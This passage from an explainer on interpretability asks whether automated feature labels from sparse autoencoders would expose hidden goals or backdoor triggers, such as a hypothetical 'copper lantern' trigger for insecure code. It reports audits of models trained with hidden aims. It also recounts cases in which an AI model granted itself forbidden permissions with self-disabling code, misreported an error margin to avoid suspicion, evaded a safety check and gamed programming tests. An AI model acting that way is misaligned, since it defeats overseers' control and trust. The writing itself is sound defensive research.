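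After a correction for the number of tests, 43 of the SAE's 65,536 features were significantly more active on the concealing responses. The analysis describes passages for two of these features, and neither feature seems to be about deception. One fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and the other on praise for the question followed by a change of subject. Both descriptions fit evasive answers, and an auditor could use them as clues, but many honest chatbots write the same phrases. When the original Llama model, which had no hidden aim, read the same responses, the difference on the second feature was about half as large, so at least part of the difference came from the wording.

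A feature near the top of such a ranking may have little influence on the behaviour, like some of the backdoor detectors. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the feature that a standard method ranked first hardly changed this figure, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

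The reason is that ordinary prompts show only how a model's output changes as its internal state varies from prompt to prompt. Removing or adding a feature can push the internal state in a direction in which those prompts never vary, and then no correlation or difference of averages can reveal what will happen. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of an intervention directly, as

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big].$$

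Here *H* is the model's internal state, Δ(*H*) is the change the researcher makes to it, and ∇*F*(*H*) measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of that state. The calculation takes one backward pass per prompt.

In tests on four models, this method correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on correlations were right in only 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than a coin toss. This may be partly because they used only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no effect for features that fire only on earlier tokens.

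The experiments used simple completion tasks, but the mathematical argument also applies to deception. It matters most to an auditor who wants to stop a model from lying, not just detect its lies.

### Where labels helped

Labels have helped in several successful investigations, but usually after researchers had narrowed down the features another way. Templeton and colleagues found most of their features by giving Claude prompts about a concept and seeing which features fired, often excluding any that also fired on contrasting prompts. The labels then let them see at a glance what each remaining feature seemed to represent.

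*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find their model's hidden aim, and that three succeeded. The successful teams' tools included SAEs, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model. The result shows that SAE features can be part of a successful audit, but not that a search of their labels would have been enough.

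*AuditBench* comes closer to measuring what labels add. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each one 16 times with different tools. The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the model, picked the 50 most active features at each token, and kept the tokens where those features shared a theme. The agent therefore saw features selected by their activations and used the descriptions to interpret them.

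Overall, the tool helped little. It helped most with one of the models that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent identified the bias in one run of 16 without the tool and in eight with it, after seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from many models, so chance may account for some of the improvement, but the features were clearly relevant. With each of three other tools, the agent identified the same model's bias in 14 or 15 runs.

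In another case, the agent failed even though the labels were accurate. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The tool found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have avoided this failure, but more complete labels would not have prevented it.

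The best evidence that features with deception labels can fire during deceptive acts comes from system cards. Anthropic tried SAE features as a practical tool in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and later used them to monitor Claude Mythos Preview's training on a large scale. For that monitoring, researchers listed concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and used pairs of contrasting texts to find matching features. They flagged any transcript on which one of those features fired more strongly than on 99% of a reference set.

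This produces many false alarms. If there were 100 such features and they fired independently, 63% of ordinary transcripts would set off at least one. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They needed this step because the features didn't distinguish text about lying from actual lying.

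In one of the remaining cases, an early version of the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code designed to disable itself afterwards. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions fired as it did so. In another, the model accidentally saw the answer to a task and reported a wider margin of error than it needed so that its result would not look suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active while it planned this. In a third, the model wrote a comment that described a way around a safety check. Features for evasion and secrecy fired although the text mentioned neither, so the wording can't explain why they were active.

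Anthropic also used a separate tool to translate the model's activations into sentences. Its output suggested that the model regarded the workaround in the third case as legitimate. The secrecy features apparently reflected the fact that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong, so "deception" would have been too strong a label there.

These are selected cases, and the system card doesn't report how often the model concealed something while the monitored features stayed silent.

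## Labels that list several meanings, and other remedies

Most pipelines ask for one short label per feature, so the label can omit a secondary meaning even when its writer has seen examples of it. The obvious fix is to allow several labels per feature. Researchers have also tried writing labels based on a feature's effect on the model's output, letting agents test draft labels on new text, and describing the model's activity at a single moment instead of describing features.

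### Five labels from a thousand excerpts

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced a method that gives every feature five labels:

1. Researchers run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% by this average, they take 1,000 excerpts at evenly spaced ranks.
2. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, so that texts with similar content lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the excerpts into five clusters. It places five centres so that the total squared distance from the excerpts to their nearest centres is as small as possible.
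3. For each cluster, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest averages, with the most active tokens in brackets, and describes what they have in common.

OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. But PRISM always produces five labels, however many meanings a feature has, so it also measures how similar the labels are. High similarity is taken as a sign of a single meaning.

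That measure doesn't show whether the labels are right. The labels for features from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs were the most similar of all those tested, but they also fitted worst.

### The best label and the average one

The researchers scored each label by having Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then comparing the feature's average activation on those texts with its average on 1,000 random texts. The score is an AUC, the chance that a text written to fit the label activates the feature more than a random text does, so guessing would give 0.5. They tested about 60 features of each kind.

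| Features | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average of five | Earlier single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 (OpenAI, 2023) |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 (output-based) |
| GPT-2 Small SAE | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 (output-based) |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 (output-based) |

The comparison of 0.85 with 0.64 is between the best of five attempts and a single attempt. One of the paper's controls shows how much this matters. When the researchers gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65, slightly more than OpenAI's label for the right neuron. PRISM's labels clearly contain real information, since 0.85 is well above 0.65, but a fair test would have given the older method five attempts too.

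The average is the better measure of whether the extra labels are true. If a neuron has five meanings, texts written for any of the five labels should activate it. On GPT-2 XL, the average label did no better than OpenAI's single one. On Gemma Scope, it scored below 0.5, which means texts written to fit the labels usually activated the features less than random texts did. The test may partly explain this low score, because it averages activation over a whole text, which suits a neuron that is always somewhat active better than an SAE feature that fires on a few tokens.

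The researchers also drew excerpts from other parts of the activation range. Excerpts from the top quarter gave the same scores as those from the top 1%. Labels written from the bottom quarter scored 0.69 at best and 0.53 on average, about the same as labels for clusters of randomly shuffled text. So PRISM helps little with weak meanings, although a test for raised activation would probably miss a weak meaning even if the label named it.

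### What happens to a rare meaning

If a secondary meaning has a 1% share, about ten of the 1,000 excerpts will show it. Whether they get a cluster of their own depends on how k-means spends its five centres. Separating two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ excerpts, whose centres are a distance *D* apart, reduces the total squared distance by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,D^2.$$

Separating ten rare excerpts from 200 others a distance *D* away reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres by about 9.5*D*². Splitting 200 ordinary excerpts into two halves a distance *d* apart reduces it by 50*d*². The rare group therefore gets its own centre only if *D* is more than about 2.3 times *d*. Otherwise the algorithm may separate leases from employment contracts and leave the ten rare excerpts among the leases. Gemini would then typically receive one of them among its 20 excerpts.

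"Copper lantern" is rarer still. The top 1% of a million passages is 10,000 passages, and PRISM would keep every tenth, giving 1,000 excerpts. These would include at least one of the two antique listings only about a fifth of the time. The contract-date feature fires on only about 2,000 passages in all. Unless the researchers removed passages where the feature doesn't fire, about 800 of the 1,000 excerpts would not activate it, which may be another reason for the poor results on SAEs.

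Ranking excerpts by average activation also makes short triggers easy to miss. A listing where the feature fires at 10 on one token and 0 on the other 511 averages 10/512, or 0.02. A contract with five dates of three tokens each, all at 7, averages about 0.2. The listing therefore ranks far below the contract even though its peak activation is higher, and in a neuron that is faintly active on most text, it might not reach the top 1%.

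Even if the antique listings form a clean cluster, its label might not show an auditor the phrase. The prompt tells Gemini not to quote words from the texts and to look for "overarching concepts" instead, so the label could be something like "old household objects". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges that using strongly activating text from one collection may make it harder to find patterns that are rare in that collection or absent from it.

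### Splitting a broad label into parts

Unlike PRISM, which groups the texts before describing them, *NeuronScope* groups the descriptions. GPT-4o first reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and drafts a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue. It then splits the draft into sentences that each state one condition, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups sentences with similar meanings, and the most central sentence in each group becomes a label.

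GPT-4o then rewrites each label for up to five rounds. It writes eight candidates per round, and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest simulation score.

The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These numbers probably overstate how many distinct meanings a typical neuron has, because the researchers chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer and some of the meanings overlap heavily. For example, one Llama neuron has three labels that describe the same subject with increasing breadth: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world.

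Rewriting the labels raised this score by 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers tested. The baseline was NeuronScope without the rewriting, so this comparison doesn't show whether several labels are better than one. The paper compares NeuronScope with an earlier single-label method only through side-by-side examples, without scores.

Part of the gain could also be luck, if the researchers used the same texts to pick the winning candidates and to report the final scores. If the 40 candidates for a label were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would still score about 0.06 above the average.

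A rare meaning can drop out even if the first draft mentions it once, because HDBSCAN treats isolated points as noise and here needs at least two sentences to form a group.

Even a prominent meaning may be missing from the final labels. The paper prints the history of the labels for one Llama neuron. The first draft began with strong activation on words like "Calculate" and "Compute", and two of the 16 conditions split from the drafts concern calculation. None of the six final labels mentions calculation; they are all about code and its symbols. The printed history may be incomplete, since one of the six labels, about plus signs in Git, does not appear among the 16 conditions. If it is complete, the method dropped the meaning that came first in the first draft.

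### Labels from what a feature does

Passages that activate a feature show only half of its role. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote labels from the other half, the feature's effect on the words the model produces. Their cheaper method, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction *d* and applies the step that normally turns the model's final internal state into scores for the next token:

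$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d).$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector before it is multiplied by $W_U$, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The largest entries of *w* belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses most. The label writer gets the 50 tokens with the largest entries and the 50 with the smallest. The other method, TokenChange, turns the feature up while the model processes 32 short prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Neither method requires searching a large collection of text.

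The researchers tested labels on both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, Gemini wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. They scored each sentence by its strongest token because a feature may fire on only one token. The same change would stop PRISM from diluting triggers. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of text and had to pick the one the model wrote with this feature turned up, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

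On one group of Gemma 2 2B SAE features, labels written from passages passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for labels from VocabProj. On the input test, labels written from passages alone passed about 57% of the time, and labels written from both passages and output tokens passed 67% of the time. So information about a feature's output can also help a label describe what makes the feature fire.

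Sometimes the text a feature fires on and the words it promotes make sense only together. One feature fires mainly on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and described complementary aspects for 23. For another 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection.

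An auditor could treat a mismatch between a feature's two labels as a warning. If the contract-date feature promoted tokens from insecure database code, its labels would look unrelated. But if 13% of ordinary features also have unrelated labels, the auditor would get about 17,000 such warnings from an SAE with 131,000 features. And if the contract-date feature promoted only dates, there would be no mismatch.

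For phrases that no collection contains, the most relevant result is about "dead" features, which never fire on the reference text. They make up as much as 29% of some Gemma 2 SAEs. For each of 1,850 dead features, the researchers used the output labels and tokens to create 150 sentences and 1,450 random strings of tokens. In the residual stream, 62% of the features fired on at least one of these inputs, compared with 9% in the MLP layers (the layers that contain the neurons). For 73% of the revived features, a start-of-text marker followed by one token was enough.

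This shows that researchers can find activating inputs without having any examples. However, the method relies on a connection between the words a feature promotes and the words that activate it. Someone who plants a backdoor can avoid this connection, for example by making "copper lantern" trigger insecure code.

### Agents that test their own labels

A label writer that sees one antique listing among nineteen contracts can't tell whether the listing is noise. It could find out by writing a few new sentences with the same phrase and running them through the model. The agents in *SAGE* work this way. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest passages and drafts four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries another sentence.

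The tests often make labels more precise. Neuronpedia's procedure had described one feature in Qwen3 4B as responding to English contractions with "n't". The agents tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". Because the agents pursue several hypotheses at once, they can also confirm largely unrelated meanings. Another Qwen feature fires on "amnesty" and also on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster".

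The evaluation covered ten features in each of four layers of three models and used GPT-5 for both methods. One measure was how often new sentences written from a label activated the feature to at least half its highest known value. SAGE did better in every layer, and its largest gain was from 12% to 67%. Simulation scores rose much less, by 0 to 0.18.

The large gains don't show that SAGE finds more meanings, because that measure only requires a label to name something that reliably activates the feature. "Dates in contracts" could score 100% without mentioning the trigger. Narrow labels also have an advantage over broad ones on this measure, and most of the paper's examples show the agents narrowing a label.

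SAGE's approach would still help with an odd example that somebody has already noticed. An agent could write "She polished the copper lantern", see an activation of 9, then try "copper kettle" and "brass lantern" and find that only "copper lantern" activates the feature. These tests take a few short runs of the model and would confirm that the suspected outlier is a secondary meaning.

But the listing must first be among the ten strongest passages, which is unlikely if many contract dates activate the feature at close to 10. The prompt also asks for patterns that several passages share. Two easy changes would be to tell the agent to test the exceptions as well and to draw its starting passages from the whole activation range.

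### Describing a moment instead of a feature

A feature's label is supposed to cover every text that activates the feature. A description of the model's internal state at one token is much easier to write because it only has to cover that state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in a short text and another copy to rebuild the state from that text alone.

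The second copy is there because nobody knows what a state really encodes, so there is no correct description to train on. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the researchers count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. *LatentQA* takes a related approach and trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations.

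During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such cases with other methods. On a benchmark where an AI agent must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

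Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this direction as part of its shift towards near-term safety work. Lindsey says one reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Investigators usually want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a list of feature labels shows that only indirectly.

The main advantage for rare triggers is that the tool can describe them however seldom they appear in ordinary text. If "copper lantern" appears in a user's message, the tool can describe the model's state at that token, even if no collection has contained the phrase. But somebody has to run the tool at that moment, so an audit that never gives the model the phrase will produce no description of its effect.

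The description could also leave the trigger out. Training rewards reconstruction rather than faithfulness, and squared error penalizes small omissions as lightly here as it does in SAEs. If the state is a vector of length 100 and the trigger contributes a part of length 9 at right angles to the rest, omitting that part adds a squared error equal to only 0.8% of the state's squared length.

Descriptions of a model's state at individual tokens could in principle produce better feature labels than the passages themselves. A small test in 2026 compared the two on 40 SAE features of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one set of labels from the five passages that activated each feature most strongly, and another from descriptions of Gemma's state at the strongest token in each of those passages. The two sets scored about the same on detection and fuzzing, and both were close to chance.

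One feature suggests why. Its three strongest passages are about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website, and so is the label written from the passages. The label written from the state descriptions is about e-commerce in general, which also fits the fourth passage, from a honey shop. But neither label fits the seventh passage, a software release note, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit. The scores came from the passages ranked sixth to fifteenth, so both labels failed largely on material their writer had not seen. With so few features and scores near chance, the test can't establish which source is better.

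### Scoring each meaning separately

The methods so far change how labels are written, but researchers still judge the results mostly by averages, under which a clause about a rare trigger earns almost nothing. They could instead divide the test passages by meaning and score each group separately. For meaning *m*, let $n_m$ be the number of passages that show it and $r_m$ the share of them that a scorer accepts on the basis of the label. The usual average is

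$$\frac{\sum_m n_m r_m}{\sum_m n_m}.$$

One alternative is to report the worst group, $\min_m r_m$. Another is to weight each passage by $h_m$, the harm of missing it:

$$\frac{\sum_m h_m n_m r_m}{\sum_m h_m n_m}.$$

Suppose that when the contract-date feature is labeled "dates in contracts", the scorer accepts 98% of the 2,000 contract passages and neither antique listing. Adding the phrase "copper lantern" to the label lowers the share of contracts accepted to 97%, but the scorer then accepts both listings. Suppose also that an auditor considers missing a trigger 10,000 times as harmful as missing a contract.

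| Score | "Dates in contracts" | Label that adds "copper lantern" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual average | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| Worst meaning | 0% | 97% |
| Harm-weighted | 8.9% | 99.7% |

The label that omits the backdoor does better on the usual average, but the label that names it does much better on the other two scores. The longer label misses 20 more contracts and catches two more listings. The exact harm weight therefore hardly matters, since the longer label is better whenever missing a listing counts as more than ten times as bad as missing a contract.

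Both alternatives need a separate check for false alarms, because otherwise the label "any English text" would get a perfect score for every meaning. In a million passages, a label with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would wrongly accept about 1,000, half the number of contracts. A researcher could report this rate next to the score or set a maximum for every label.

The worst score is also noisy when the groups are small. Suppose a feature has ten meanings, and a label leads the scorer to accept 90% of the passages for each. If the test includes only ten passages per meaning, there is about a 52% chance that at least one group will score 70% or less. An agent like SAGE's could write more test passages for each meaning, but it would have to check that they activate the feature.

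A harder problem is that someone must know the meanings before scoring them. PRISM's clusters, the parts of a NeuronScope draft and an auditor's own list of worries could all supply some, but an unlisted meaning gets no score. A partial solution is to collect every passage that activates the feature but fits none of the listed meanings. With the short label, these would be the two antique listings and the 40 contracts that the scorer wrongly rejected. A person could read all 42 in a few minutes and would probably notice the lanterns. This would not work for a phrase that does not appear in the collection.

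### What the remedies cost

These methods take much more computing than producing a single label. PRISM needs about nine minutes per feature on one high-end graphics processor, so the 131,000 features of one large SAE would take that processor more than two years, not counting scoring. SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per round of tests, or roughly 3.5 billion tokens for one round on every feature in that SAE. NeuronScope can require scores for 200 candidate labels for a neuron with five meanings. A large laboratory could pay for this, but it would have to repeat the work for other layers and for each new version of a model.

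People also couldn't read all the leftover passages at this scale. At 42 per feature, one SAE would produce about 5.5 million of them, so a language model would have to sort them first. The model might discard the antique listings as noise, for the same reasons a label writer would.

More labels also mean more false leads. Five labels for each of 131,000 features make 655,000 labels. If one in a thousand wrongly mentioned deception, an auditor searching for that word would get about 655 irrelevant results, compared with 131 if each feature had only one label. PRISM's average scores suggest that wrong labels may be much more common than that.

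Auditors can reduce this work by giving every feature a quick label and keeping the more thorough methods for features that seem important, such as those that fire more on suspicious transcripts than on ordinary ones. However, a feature with a hidden trigger may not seem important until the trigger appears. Auditors could also apply the thorough methods to a random sample of features. They would probably miss any particular backdoor this way, but they could estimate how often quick labels leave out something that the thorough methods can find.
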